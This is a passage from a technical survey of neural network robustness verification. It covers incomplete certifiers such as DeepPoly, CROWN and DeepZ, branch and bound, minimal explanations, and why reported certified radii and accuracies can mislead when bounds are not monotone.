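$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5) - 1.5\bigr) + 0.25$$

at the input $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ with $\varepsilon = 1$. The margin is never below 0.25, so the class never changes and the minimal explanation is the empty set. DeepPoly gives the following bounds:

| Free features | Input to the outer ReLU | Lower slope | Certified lower bound |
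|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $[-0.5, 1.5]$ | 1 | $-0.25$ |
| $x_2$ | $[-1.5, 0.5]$ | 0 | $0.25$ |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $[-2.5, 1.5]$ | 0 | $0.25$ |

If the algorithm tests $x_1$ first, the proof fails and $x_1$ stays in the explanation. The algorithm then frees $x_2$ and stops. But DeepPoly can certify the region in which both features are free, and the algorithm would have found that region by testing $x_2$ first or by testing $x_1$ again at the end.

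Repeated passes do not always help. Suppose we add a second copy of the outer ReLU with $x_1$ and $x_2$ swapped, and keep the constant at 0.25. Freeing either feature alone now gives a bound of $-0.25$, while freeing both gives 0.25, so no search that frees one feature at a time gets past the first step.

### What minimality means for an incomplete certifier

An explanation can therefore be minimal in three senses. In the strongest, freeing any of the features would allow the network's predicted class to change. In the other two, the certifier can't prove robustness whichever single feature is freed, or whichever group of features is freed. These two senses are equivalent for a verdict-monotone certifier.

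*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for circuits, which are subsets of a language model's components that suffice for some behaviour. It also describes a simple test of monotonicity, which is to add random components to accepted circuits and count how often the verifier rejects the result. One could test DeepPoly in the same way by running it on random subregions of certified regions and counting how often it fails to certify them.

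De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, show that minimality relative to a verifier may reveal little about a large network. They used a branch-and-bound verifier built on α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 60 seconds per test. For a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the usual algorithm took four hours per MNIST image and returned explanations of 452 pixels on average. The verifier found no input that changed the class, so the tests did not show that any of those pixels was needed.

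Their alternative sorts the features into three groups: those the verifier has proved harmless, those for which it has found a change of class, and unknowns. It leaves the unknowns free in later tests, which enlarges the tested regions and makes it easier to find inputs that change the class. On the same network, explanations grew slightly to 457 pixels on average, but the verifier found a change of class for 207 of these, and the average time fell to 74 minutes. These averages cover only three images.

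De Palma and colleagues call the resulting explanation verifier-optimal. One condition is that the verifier can't prove robustness if any one more feature is freed along with the harmless ones. In their own nine-feature example, the explanation is sufficient but violates this condition. With features 1 to 5 free, the verifier can still prove robustness when feature 8 is freed too, and the usual algorithm frees it. The new algorithm tests feature 8 while the unknown feature 7 is also free, finds a change of class, and puts feature 8 in the explanation.

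*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each feature on a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network's output is a set that contains the original output, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If a test fails, the method checks whether the counterexample also changes the original network's class. If it doesn't, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tests the same feature again. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, this reduced the average explanation from 409 pixels to 204. The final explanation is minimal for the original network only if the verifier eventually decides every test.

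### Freeing many features with one objective

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, apply the idea of reusing an objective to explanations. They run CROWN once on a large region and use the resulting objectives to decide which features to free together. Let $L_k(x') = a_k \cdot x' + b_k$ be the objective for rival $k$, and let $x$ be the original input. If only the features in a set $A$ vary, each by up to $\varepsilon$, the objective can fall by at most $\varepsilon \sum_{j \in A} |a_{kj}|$. Freeing all of $A$ is therefore safe if

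$$\varepsilon \sum_{j \in A} |a_{kj}| \;\le\; L_k(x) \quad \text{for every rival } k .$$

The task is to find the largest such set. This is PARADE's linear program, except that each feature is either freed or fixed, and every rival class has its own constraint. Sorting the features by $|a_{kj}|$ solves the problem when there are only two classes. It is NP-hard with more classes, so FAME adds features greedily. On four small image classifiers, the greedy method took about a second or less and freed six to nine fewer features than an exact solver.

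CROWN's bounds are often useless if every feature can vary at once. FAME therefore runs CROWN on the set of inputs in which at most $m$ features differ from the original, and tries every $m$. After freeing a batch of features, FAME recomputes the bounds on a region in which the freed features and at most $m$ others can vary. Boumazouza and colleagues expect tighter bounds on smaller regions. CROWN doesn't guarantee this, but a looser bound can only cause FAME to miss features it could have freed, because FAME never takes back a feature it has freed.

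Finally, FAME tests the remaining features one at a time with CROWN. Boumazouza and colleagues say that the certified set of free features then can't grow under the chosen relaxation, and that minimality is "relative to the verifier". The examples above show that even this weaker claim needs either a monotone certifier or further tests of rejected features and groups.

FAME's explanations were passed to VeriX+, a faster successor of VeriX that uses an exact verifier, to measure what the incomplete certifier had missed. The table gives the average number of features per explanation and the average time for MNIST digits and GTSRB traffic signs.

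| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 (14 s) | 225.1 (9 s) | 224.4 (14 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 (57 s) | 122.1 (6 s) | 113.5 (34 s) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 (56 s) | 332.7 (5 s) | 332.7 (9 s) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 (185 s) | 322.4 (7 s) | 322.4 (138 s) |

The exact verifier removed about 7% of the features on the convolutional MNIST network and almost none on the other three. The search order mattered more. On three of the networks, FAME's explanations were smaller than those of VeriX+ alone. This is possible even though only VeriX+ aims for true minimality, because a minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. On the fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's explanations were 6% larger, which contradicts the paper's claim that FAME consistently produces smaller ones.

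## Splitting a region and reusing bounds

When a certifier fails on a region, a verifier can cut the region into parts and run the certifier on each one. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of undecided subproblems, which at first contains only the whole region, and repeats three steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a certified lower bound on the margin.
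2. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem. If a point in it violates the property, stop and report that point.
3. Otherwise, split the subproblem and add the parts to the list.

The proof is complete when the list is empty.

### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

Input splitting cuts a box in two along one coordinate. Neuron splitting picks an unstable ReLU and separates the inputs that make it active from those that make it inactive. The ReLU is linear in each part, so its relaxation error disappears. $N$ unstable ReLUs have at most $2^N$ combinations of signs, so the search ends as long as the verifier solves the linear problem that remains once it has fixed every sign.

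The inputs that make a neuron active usually don't form a box, so the verifier has to impose the sign of the neuron's input as a constraint. For example, in the active part of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$ on $[-3, 2]$, the ReLU equals $x$, so back-substitution gives $x + 0.5$. Over the whole interval, this expression has a minimum of $-2.5$ at $x = -3$, which is outside the active part.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe how the verifier α,β-CROWN avoids this with Lagrange multipliers. Since $x \ge 0$ in the active part, subtracting $\beta x$ for any $\beta \ge 0$ can only lower the expression:

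$$x + 0.5 \;\ge\; x + 0.5 - \beta x .$$

With $\beta = 1$, the right side is 0.5 everywhere, which is the exact minimum. With $\beta = 1 - \lambda$, it is $\lambda x + 0.5$, the objective for the undivided problem with lower slope $\lambda$. With the best multiplier, the bound for this part is therefore never worse than the bound for the undivided problem.

The obvious place to split a ReLU is at 0, but a sine or a sigmoid has no obvious splitting point. Shi and colleagues precompute a table of splitting points, choosing each to minimise the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. Like DeepPoly's area rule, this criterion does not account for how the margin depends on the neuron, but it works well in practice. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, their method raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%.

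### When a part has a worse bound than the whole

Splitting the input region can make DeepPoly's bound worse. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$, splitting $[-3, 2]$ at $-1$ reduces the lower bound from 0.5 to $-0.5$, because DeepPoly switches slope on $[-1, 2]$, as described earlier.

Branch and bound would never make this cut, because it doesn't split a region it has already proved. The loss matters when the certifier narrowly fails on a region for some other reason. Consider the margin

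$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 0.5x_2 + 0.25$$

for $x_1$ in $[-3, 2]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$. The second and third terms add up to $0.5|x_2|$, so the margin is never below 0.25. DeepPoly uses slope 0 for both ReLUs and gets $-0.25$. All of the error comes from $x_2$, and cutting the box at $x_2 = 0$ proves the property in two parts.

A common rule is to halve the longest side of the box, which here is the $x_1$ side. Cutting at $x_1 = -0.5$ leaves the bound at $-0.25$ on the left half and lowers it to $-0.75$ on the right half. The search succeeds in removing both the original error and this added error only after dividing the box into nine parts.

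The triangle relaxation's bounds do not get looser on a smaller region if the pre-activation bounds for that region lie within those for the larger one. Anderson and colleagues also showed that splitting the input region into finitely many pieces can eliminate the relaxation error. With one hidden layer, splitting at every neuron's threshold is enough, because the network is linear on each piece.

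### What a part can inherit

Everything the certifier proved about a box also holds on its parts, so a verifier can pass information down to them instead of starting over. The table compares the information it could keep. The second column gives how many numbers the verifier stores per subproblem to prove one margin on an aircraft collision-avoidance (ACAS Xu) network with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. The third column gives the number of parts the two-input example needs under the longest-side rule.

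| Inherited from the parent | Numbers to store | Parts in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9 |
| Final bound | 1 | 9 |
| Pre-activation bounds | 600 | 9 |
| Certification objective | 6 | 8 |
| Lower slopes | Up to 300 | 7 |

Keeping the better of the parent's and the child's final bounds takes almost no extra computation and guarantees that splitting never makes the reported bound worse. But it can't prove anything new, because the parent's bound was not positive.

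The parent's objective can give a tighter bound, since its minimum may be higher on the smaller box. In the example, the first objective is $-0.5x_2 + 0.25$. Its minimum is 0.25 on any part where $x_2$ is negative, so it proves one part that a fresh run of DeepPoly leaves undecided. It doesn't help where $x_2$ is positive, because it still includes the parent's relaxation error from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$.

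Reusing the slopes solves both problems. The certifier recomputes the objective, so it benefits from neurons that have become stable, but it does not switch the slope at $x_1$. By the fixed-slope theorem, the resulting bound is never worse than the parent's if the pre-activation bounds come from back-substitution through the same lines. The old slopes may still be worse than the ones DeepPoly would choose now, and trying both means running the certifier twice. A verifier that tunes slopes by gradient ascent can start from the old ones.

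A verifier can also intersect each neuron's old and new pre-activation bounds. The bounds are then nested, so the triangle relaxation is monotone, but DeepPoly still may not be. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$, intersecting $[-3, 2]$ with $[-1, 2]$ gives $[-1, 2]$, and the slope switches as before. Tighter pre-activation bounds can also loosen the final bound, as the earlier example with inputs $x$ and $t$ showed, so it is safer to keep the parent's final bound too.

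Published tools differ in what they reuse. According to Shi and colleagues, when α,β-CROWN splits a neuron, it updates that neuron's pre-activation bounds and leaves the others unchanged. This saves one back-substitution for each of the other neurons. It also keeps the area rule from switching their slopes, because the rule depends only on the pre-activation bounds. However, the reused bounds may be looser than recomputed ones. The algorithm that Boetius and colleagues published for bounding probabilities reuses no bounds, because it stores only the boxes and runs CROWN afresh on each.

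### Why the search can still finish

Branch and bound requires the error in the bounds to vanish as the boxes shrink, but the bounds don't have to improve at every split. Boetius and colleagues proved that CROWN's error vanishes in this way by comparing CROWN with the cruder interval method described earlier, which leaves a ReLU's input interval unchanged unless the neuron is always inactive.

The comparison works because a certification objective is the output of a simplified network, in which back-substitution has replaced each unstable ReLU with one of its two bounding lines. Both lines map every value in the cruder method's interval for that neuron to a value in the same interval, and stable neurons also stay within the cruder intervals. The simplified network's output therefore lies within the cruder method's final bounds. This holds for every lower slope from 0 to 1, so it also covers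 DeepPoly and α-CROWN.

The cruder method's error is easy to control. Call the longest side of a box its width $w$. A layer with weight matrix $W$ multiplies the width by at most $\|W\|$, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and the cruder ReLU rule never increases it. The width of the final interval is therefore at most

$$L\,w, \qquad L = \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_m\| .$$

Suppose the true margin is at least $\delta > 0$ on the whole region. On a box of width $w$, the cruder interval contains a value of at least $\delta$ and has width at most $Lw$, so its lower end is at least $\delta - Lw$. CROWN's lower bound is at least as high, so every box narrower than $\delta/L$ passes, whatever its parent's bound was.

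For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5$, $L$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.5, so DeepPoly certifies every interval shorter than 0.5. In practice it often needs much less splitting than this. Halving the failed interval $[-1, 2]$ once is enough, because DeepPoly returns to slope 0 on $[-1, 0.5]$ and is exact on $[0.5, 2]$.

The guarantee is weak for networks with many inputs. If the region has width $D$ and $d$ input coordinates, halving every side until the boxes are narrow enough can produce up to $(2DL/\delta)^d$ boxes. That number may be manageable for the 5 inputs of an ACAS Xu network but not for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. $L$ can also be very large in a deep network, since it is the product of the worst row sums of all the layers.

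The search also has to reach every undecided box eventually and keep cutting every coordinate. Halving the longest side meets the second condition. Boetius and colleagues got their best results with another rule, BaBSB, which uses interval arithmetic to estimate which cut will help most. Their completeness theorem doesn't cover BaBSB, but it covers a variant that halves the longest side at regular intervals and performed about as well.

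### Bounding the probability of a bad output

Boetius and colleagues use a search of this kind to bound the probability of an acceptable output. Each box that CROWN proves acceptable raises the lower bound, and each box that it proves unacceptable reduces the upper bound. The algorithm never revisits a box once it is proved either way, so the bounds on the probability never get worse, even though CROWN's bounds on the network can.

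One test used the ACAS Xu networks and a safety property that some of them violate. The table shows bounds on the share of inputs that violate the property. The exact values and their running times come from ProVe_SLR, a tool built for this kind of counting, which ran on a more powerful computer.

| Result | Network $N_{4,3}$ | Network $N_{4,9}$ | Network $N_{5,8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
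| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact share | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact share | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

The first minute gives a useful estimate, but progress then slows because the undecided boxes lie along the boundary between good and bad outputs. A statistical tool, ε-ProVe, computes an upper limit that holds with 99.9% confidence. Boetius and colleagues computed a tighter limit in less time in 13 of 36 cases, and their limits are guaranteed to hold.

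They also bounded the probability of each of the five possible outputs near 25 randomly chosen inputs. These 125 problems took 21 seconds each on average. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took an average of 33 minutes on the same kind of problem, according to its developers, who used better hardware and different inputs.

The fairness tests checked whether a network accepts people from a disadvantaged group at nearly the same rate as people from an advantaged one. A common requirement is that the first rate be at least 80% of the second. On an existing benchmark of tiny networks with two or three inputs, the new algorithm solved four more problems within 15 minutes than its predecessor, FairSquare. On the problems both solved, the new algorithm's median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare.

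On a harder benchmark based on US census data, the algorithm handled up to seven input variables in less than 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion possible inputs. With four variables, increasing the network from 10 neurons to as many as 10,000 made little difference to the running time. Boetius and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the larger networks were no more accurate and may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

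Neuron splitting, which the strongest ordinary verifiers use, is hard to apply here because it produces regions that are not boxes, and calculating the probability of such a region takes a lot of computation.

### Cutting along a neuron's threshold

Input splitting has trouble when the difficult points lie along a diagonal. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example

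$$\max(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$$

on the unit square, where the goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The second ReLU changes state on the diagonal $x = y$. Consider a small square of width $w$ in the corner at $x = y = 1$. The input to that ReLU ranges over $[-w, w]$, and DeepPoly's upper bound on the output is $1 + w/2$. The error shrinks in proportion to the width, as the convergence argument predicts, but it never reaches zero. Splitting into boxes can therefore prove that the output stays below 1.01, but not that it never exceeds 1.

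A single cut along the diagonal is enough to show that the output never exceeds 1, because the output is $y$ on one side and $x$ on the other, and both are at most 1. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, makes such cuts by rotating the coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut. It then encloses each part in a box in the new coordinates.

In this example, the new box around each triangle contains points outside the triangle, and rotation alone leaves the upper bound on the output at 1.5. But DCut records that the second ReLU is now stable. It runs the analysis again in the original coordinates with this fact and gets the correct bound of 1. More generally, it keeps the tighter of the old and new numerical bounds for every neuron, including the outputs.

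For a neuron in a deeper layer, the analysis has only a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the neuron's input. DCut therefore splits the region into up to three parts. The neuron is certainly active where the lower bound is positive, certainly inactive where the upper bound is negative, and undecided in the remaining part.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 tool that splits one input at a time, on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of cases. In one case it proved the property with 64 subproblems, compared with about 33,000 for ReluVal, and in another with 17,532 instead of 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because every cut requires solving linear programs. It still finished 90.6% of the problems in less than 10 seconds. Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that the search always ends.

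### Using the exact region in the final step

One way to benefit from diagonal constraints with less computation is to compute the linear bound on a box, as usual, but minimise it over only the part of the box that satisfies the constraints. Since the linear function stays fixed, this can't make the bound worse.

Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025 as part of α,β-CROWN, uses linear constraints in this way to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% in tests by its own developers. The method finds the exact optimum over the clipped box when there is one constraint, but it handles multiple constraints one after another, which is fast on a graphics processor and only approximate.

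Fit-LRP solves the last step exactly by dividing the region of interest into convex pieces and solving a linear program on each one, using only the final linear bound. Each program has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, so it takes little compute. Yarbrough and colleagues tested it on control engineering problems where the goal is to prove that a function is negative on a region. In a spacecraft docking problem, the upper bound was $+23.1$ over the enclosing box, at a corner outside the region, but $-0.82$ over the region itself, which completed the proof without any splitting.

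The next table gives the total number of subproblems and the running time for three systems. The first three methods analyse each region separately on one processor core, and the last method analyses the whole domain at once on a graphics processor.

| Method | Spacecraft (8 regions) | Robot arm (3,068 regions) | Epidemic control (2,710 regions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-and-Verify | 28 (6.6 s) | 303,942 (9,701 s) | 474,538 (6,078 s) |
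| Clip-and-Verify with Fit-LRP | 8 (5.1 s) | 167,795 (8,806 s) | 366,869 (5,791 s) |
| Simple search with Fit-LRP | 8 (3.0 s) | 135,290 (8,253 s) | 38,356 (4,178 s) |
| Clip-and-Verify, whole domain | 21 (7.5 s) | 56.5 million (27,205 s) | 127.3 million (25,665 s) |

Adding Fit-LRP to Clip-and-Verify cut the number of subproblems by 45% on the robot arm problem, but the running time by only 9%. The benefit was much larger on the hardest regions. One region of the robot arm problem has 11 slanted sides, and the function comes within about $0.00005$ of zero there. Clip-and-Verify alone needed 36,372 subproblems for this region, and adding Fit-LRP reduced that to 1,890.

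Yarbrough and colleagues emphasise that Fit-LRP on a single core was up to 6.1 times faster than α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor, a figure from the epidemic problem. Most of that gain comes from treating the regions separately, since Clip-and-Verify alone was already 4.2 times faster on one core when it treated them that way.

### Certifiers inside control loops

When a neural network controls a physical system, its output changes the state, which becomes the network's next input. Reachability analysis tracks a box that contains every state the system could be in and needs new bounds on the network each time the box moves.

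*A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* presents such a method and assumes that the network has a monotone inclusion function, meaning interval bounds that never widen when the input box shrinks. It suggests CROWN as a way to get one. Running CROWN afresh on every box does not meet this assumption, but using its linear bounds on a fixed outer box does. Suppose CROWN proves that

$$\underline{C}x + \underline{d} \;\le\; N(x) \;\le\; \overline{C}x + \overline{d} \quad \text{for every } x \in Y .$$

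For any box $X$ inside $Y$, the minimum of the left side and the maximum of the right side over $X$ are valid bounds on the network's output, and they never loosen as $X$ shrinks. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* calls this kind of rule a localized inclusion function because it is valid only inside $Y$.

Localized bounds suit reachability analysis, which needs bounds on many parts of the same box. How fast one side of the box can move outwards depends only on the states on that side. A box with $n$ state variables has $2n$ sides, and a single run of CROWN provides bounds for all of them. Bounding the control separately on each side also preserves the relation between state and control. If the controller returns $-x$ and $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, the control on the side $x = 1$ is exactly $-1$, which pushes the state back. An analysis that used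 only the controller's full output range would have to allow for $+1$ there as well. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis* applies its framework to a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

However, the toolbox's method recomputes the linear bounds on the current box as the analysis moves forward, so the bounds are monotone among the parts of one box but not from one box to another. Take a system whose next state is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. CROWN's bounds put the next state in $[0, 2]$ if the starting interval is $[-3, 2]$, but in $[-1, 2]$ if it is the smaller interval $[-1, 2]$. In the second case, every later step gives the same interval. The analysis can therefore prove that the next state is never negative for the larger starting interval but not for the smaller one.

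Both results are sound, but engineers can't assume that a more precise measurement of the starting state will lead to a tighter prediction.

Keeping the linear bounds from $[-3, 2]$, which are $0 \le \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le 0.4x + 1.2$, would fix this example because they again give $[0, 2]$ on $[-1, 2]$. But old bounds can be loose on a much smaller box. On $[-1, 0]$ they allow outputs up to 1.2, although the true output is always 0. An analysis can compute both sets of bounds and intersect the resulting intervals, which is sound and never looser than either. Once the box extends outside $[-3, 2]$, the old bounds are no longer valid, and the analysis has to run the certifier again on a new outer box.

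## How far a certified radius or accuracy figure can be relied on

Papers on robust networks usually report certified radii and certified accuracy. A certified radius is the size of a ball around one input on which a certifier has proved that the predicted class stays the same. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a certifier proves robust at a chosen radius. To find a certified radius, or to plot certified accuracy against radius, researchers run a certifier on balls of different sizes around each input. A certifier whose bounds can loosen on a smaller ball may therefore distort both figures.

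### Finding a radius by bisection

Bisection starts from two radii, one at which the proof succeeds (usually 0) and one at which it fails. It runs the certifier at the midpoint, which then replaces the lower radius if the proof succeeds and the upper radius if it fails. Each run halves the gap, so ten runs reduce a gap of 1 to less than 0.001. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this search as part of Fast-Lin. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, use twelve halvings on a logarithmic scale to find radii for networks that process long texts.

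After a failure, bisection ignores all larger radii. This works for an exact verifier, as Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove. They study edits to a network, such as switching off some neurons, and ask how far they can enlarge a box of inputs before the edit stops having its intended effect. A true property stays true on smaller boxes, so the radii at which it holds form an interval starting at 0. Bisection finds the end of that interval to within $\tau$ in at most

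$$2 + \lceil \log_2(\varepsilon_{\max}/\tau) \rceil$$

queries, where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest radius considered. For $\varepsilon_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau = 0.001$, that is 12 queries.

The guarantee requires the solver to answer every query. Uddin and colleagues count a timeout as a failure, so the radius they return is still correct but may be much smaller than the true one. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025), the time limit also affects which radii the search tries. The search doubles the radius until a method fails to finish a proof and then bisects, so two methods can test different radii on the same input.

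An incomplete certifier can fail at any radius, however much time it has. Bisection can be relied on to find the largest radius the certifier can prove only if the certifier is verdict-monotone on balls with the same centre. Interval bounds are, and Xie and Alanwar prove this for their own interval analysis. They also report radii computed with zonotopes, which their proof does not cover. Bisection is also justified for some statistical certificates. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies a classifier that averages over noisy copies of the input, using a formula for the guarantee that is monotone in the radius.

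Some searches rely on monotonicity without a proof. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) looks for the largest ball in which adversarial examples make up no more than a given share of the inputs. Its binary search assumes that this share grows with the radius, which the paper describes as usual but unproven. The assumption can fail even when the share is calculated exactly, because a larger ball may add mostly inputs that are not adversarial.

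### A gap in the radii that DeepZ can prove

The zonotope certifier DeepZ can succeed at small radii, fail at medium ones and succeed again at larger ones. Consider the margin

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{x}{3} + 0.05$$

around the input $x = -1$. Its true minimum is 0.05, at $x = 0$, so the classification is robust at every radius. As before, a ReLU whose input stays positive can supply the linear term exactly.

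At radius $r$, the input ranges from $l = -1-r$ to $u = r-1$. Up to $r = 1$, the ReLU is inactive and DeepZ is exact. Beyond that, its lower line has slope

$$\lambda = \frac{u}{u-l} = \frac{r-1}{2r},$$

and the certification objective is $(\lambda - \tfrac13)x + 0.05$. The slope $\lambda$ reaches $\tfrac13$ at $r = 3$. Below that radius the objective decreases with $x$ and has its minimum at the right end of the interval. Above it, the minimum is at the left end. Substituting the two ends gives the certified lower bound:

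$$b(r) = \begin{cases} 0.05 - \dfrac{(3-r)(r-1)}{6r} & \text{if } 1 < r \le 3 \\[2ex] 0.05 - \dfrac{(r-3)(r+1)}{6r} & \text{if } r > 3 . \end{cases}$$

The first expression is positive when $r^2 - 3.7r + 3 > 0$, that is, when $r < 1.2$ or $r > 2.5$. The second is positive when $r^2 - 2.3r - 3 < 0$, that is, when $r$ is below about 3.23. DeepZ therefore certifies radii below 1.2, fails from 1.2 to 2.5, and certifies again from 2.5 to about 3.23. Rounding cannot explain the failure, because at $r \approx 1.73$ the bound falls to about $-0.04$, almost as far below zero as the true minimum is above it.

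Bisection on $[0, 4]$ first tests 2, which fails. It then tests 1 (success), 1.5 (failure), 1.25 (failure) and 1.125 (success), and converges to 1.2. Bisection on $[0, 6]$ first tests 3, which succeeds, and ends near 3.23. The starting interval changes the reported radius by a factor of 2.7. Fast-Lin uses the same two lines as DeepZ, so its binary search would give the same results here.

Keeping the objective from a failed run can recover part of the loss. At $r = 2$, the slope is $\tfrac14$ and the objective is $0.05 - x/12$. This is negative at the right end of the interval, $x = 1$, but positive for every $x$ below 0.6. The failed run therefore proves robustness at every radius below 1.6, a larger range than bisection on $[0, 4]$ finds with fresh runs alone.

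### DeepPoly, pixel limits and depth

DeepPoly has no such gap on this network. As shown earlier, its first-layer slopes never switch between boxes with the same centre, so its bounds are monotone on these boxes when the network has one hidden layer. The same holds for balls in any norm, because a ball extends equally far in opposite directions. Bisection therefore finds the largest radius that DeepPoly can certify. In the example, the ReLU is inactive at $x = -1$, so DeepPoly uses slope 0 and certifies every radius below 1.15.

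For image classifiers, limits on pixel values can make the input region asymmetric around the original image. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, define the input region as the part of the ball in which every pixel lies between 0 and 1, and Uddin and colleagues cut their boxes to the same range. Cutting a ball on one side moves the centre of the remaining box. A black pixel has value 0, so its range is $[0, \varepsilon]$, and the centre of that range, $\varepsilon/2$, moves away from 0 as soon as the radius exceeds zero.

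DeepPoly can fail to certify a region but certify a larger one that contains it. This happens for the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.6) + 0.1$ around $x = 0.7$, with $x$ limited to $[0, 1]$. The neuron is active at 0.7, so DeepPoly starts with slope 1. Once the neuron is unstable, the lower bound is $0.2 - r$, so the proof fails for $0.2 \le r < 0.5$. Beyond $r = 0.3$, the right end of the interval stays at 1 while the left end keeps moving, and the interval's centre reaches the neuron's threshold of 0.6 at $r = 0.5$. From that radius on, DeepPoly uses slope 0 and the bound is 0.1, so the proof succeeds even when the interval covers the whole pixel range.

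Bisection on $[0, 1]$ starts at 0.5, where the two areas are equal. In exact arithmetic, DeepPoly takes slope 0, succeeds, and then certifies the full range. CROWN as published takes slope 1 in a tie, fails, and ends at 0.2.

With a second hidden layer, DeepPoly can have a gap even without pixel limits. An earlier example was

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2.5\bigr) + 0.25$$

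around $x = 0$. The outer ReLU's input has an upper bound of $r + 0.5$. Its lower bound is $0.5 - r$ up to $r = 2$ and $4.5 - 3r$ after that, because the relaxation of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ loosens as the ball grows. The negative side becomes as long as the positive side at $r = 2.5$, where DeepPoly switches to slope 0. It certifies radii below 0.75, fails from there to 2.5, and certifies every radius from 2.5 up. Bisection on $[0, 4]$ returns about 0.75.

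### What a reported radius proves

A successful run at radius $R$ proves robustness on the ball of radius $R$ and on every smaller ball, even if the certifier fails when run on the smaller ball itself. The reported radius is therefore a lower bound on the distance from the input to the nearest change of class, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe CROWN's results as certified lower bounds on the smallest adversarial change.

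A failed run of an incomplete certifier does not give an upper bound on the safe radius. Getting one requires an input that the network assigns to a different class, so Uddin and colleagues run attacks alongside bound propagation to get both an upper and a lower bound.

The search can also make comparisons between certifiers misleading. For the margin around $x = -1$, the largest radius that DeepZ can certify is 3.23, and the largest for DeepPoly is 1.15. Bisection on $[0, 4]$ returns 1.2 and 1.15, which makes the two look about equally good. The binary search for uniform shrinking in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* could have missed larger boxes in the same way, which would make that baseline look weaker than it was. Nobody has published a measurement of how often this happens on trained networks.

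Nurlanov and colleagues define the certified radius as the supremum of the radii, up to a chosen limit, at which the certifier succeeds. This definition gives the right answer even if the certifier fails at some smaller radii, but they compute the radius by searching for the point where the bound crosses zero. The computed radius matches the defined one if the bound is continuous and gets strictly worse as the radius grows. In the example, DeepZ's bound crosses zero three times, and a root finder could return any of the crossings.

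Their own figures avoid this problem because they use interval bounds. At 75% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, their training method gave an average certified radius of 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for an earlier method. A similar comparison based on CROWN or zonotopes would need a further check, such as trying a few radii above the first failure. This can find larger certified radii, but no finite set of tests can rule out another certified radius between the tested ones.

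### Certified accuracy that rises with the radius

True robust accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, but certified accuracy can if the certifier handles each radius independently. Suppose a test set consists of the four inputs 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, all with the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.6) + 0.1$ and the pixel range $[0, 1]$. DeepPoly fails to certify an input $c$ in this set when the radius is at least $c - 0.5$ but less than $c - 0.2$.

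| Radius | Inputs on which DeepPoly fails | Certified accuracy, fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | none | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.35 | 0.7, 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.55 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 25% |
| 0.65 | 0.9, 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 0.85 | none | 100% |

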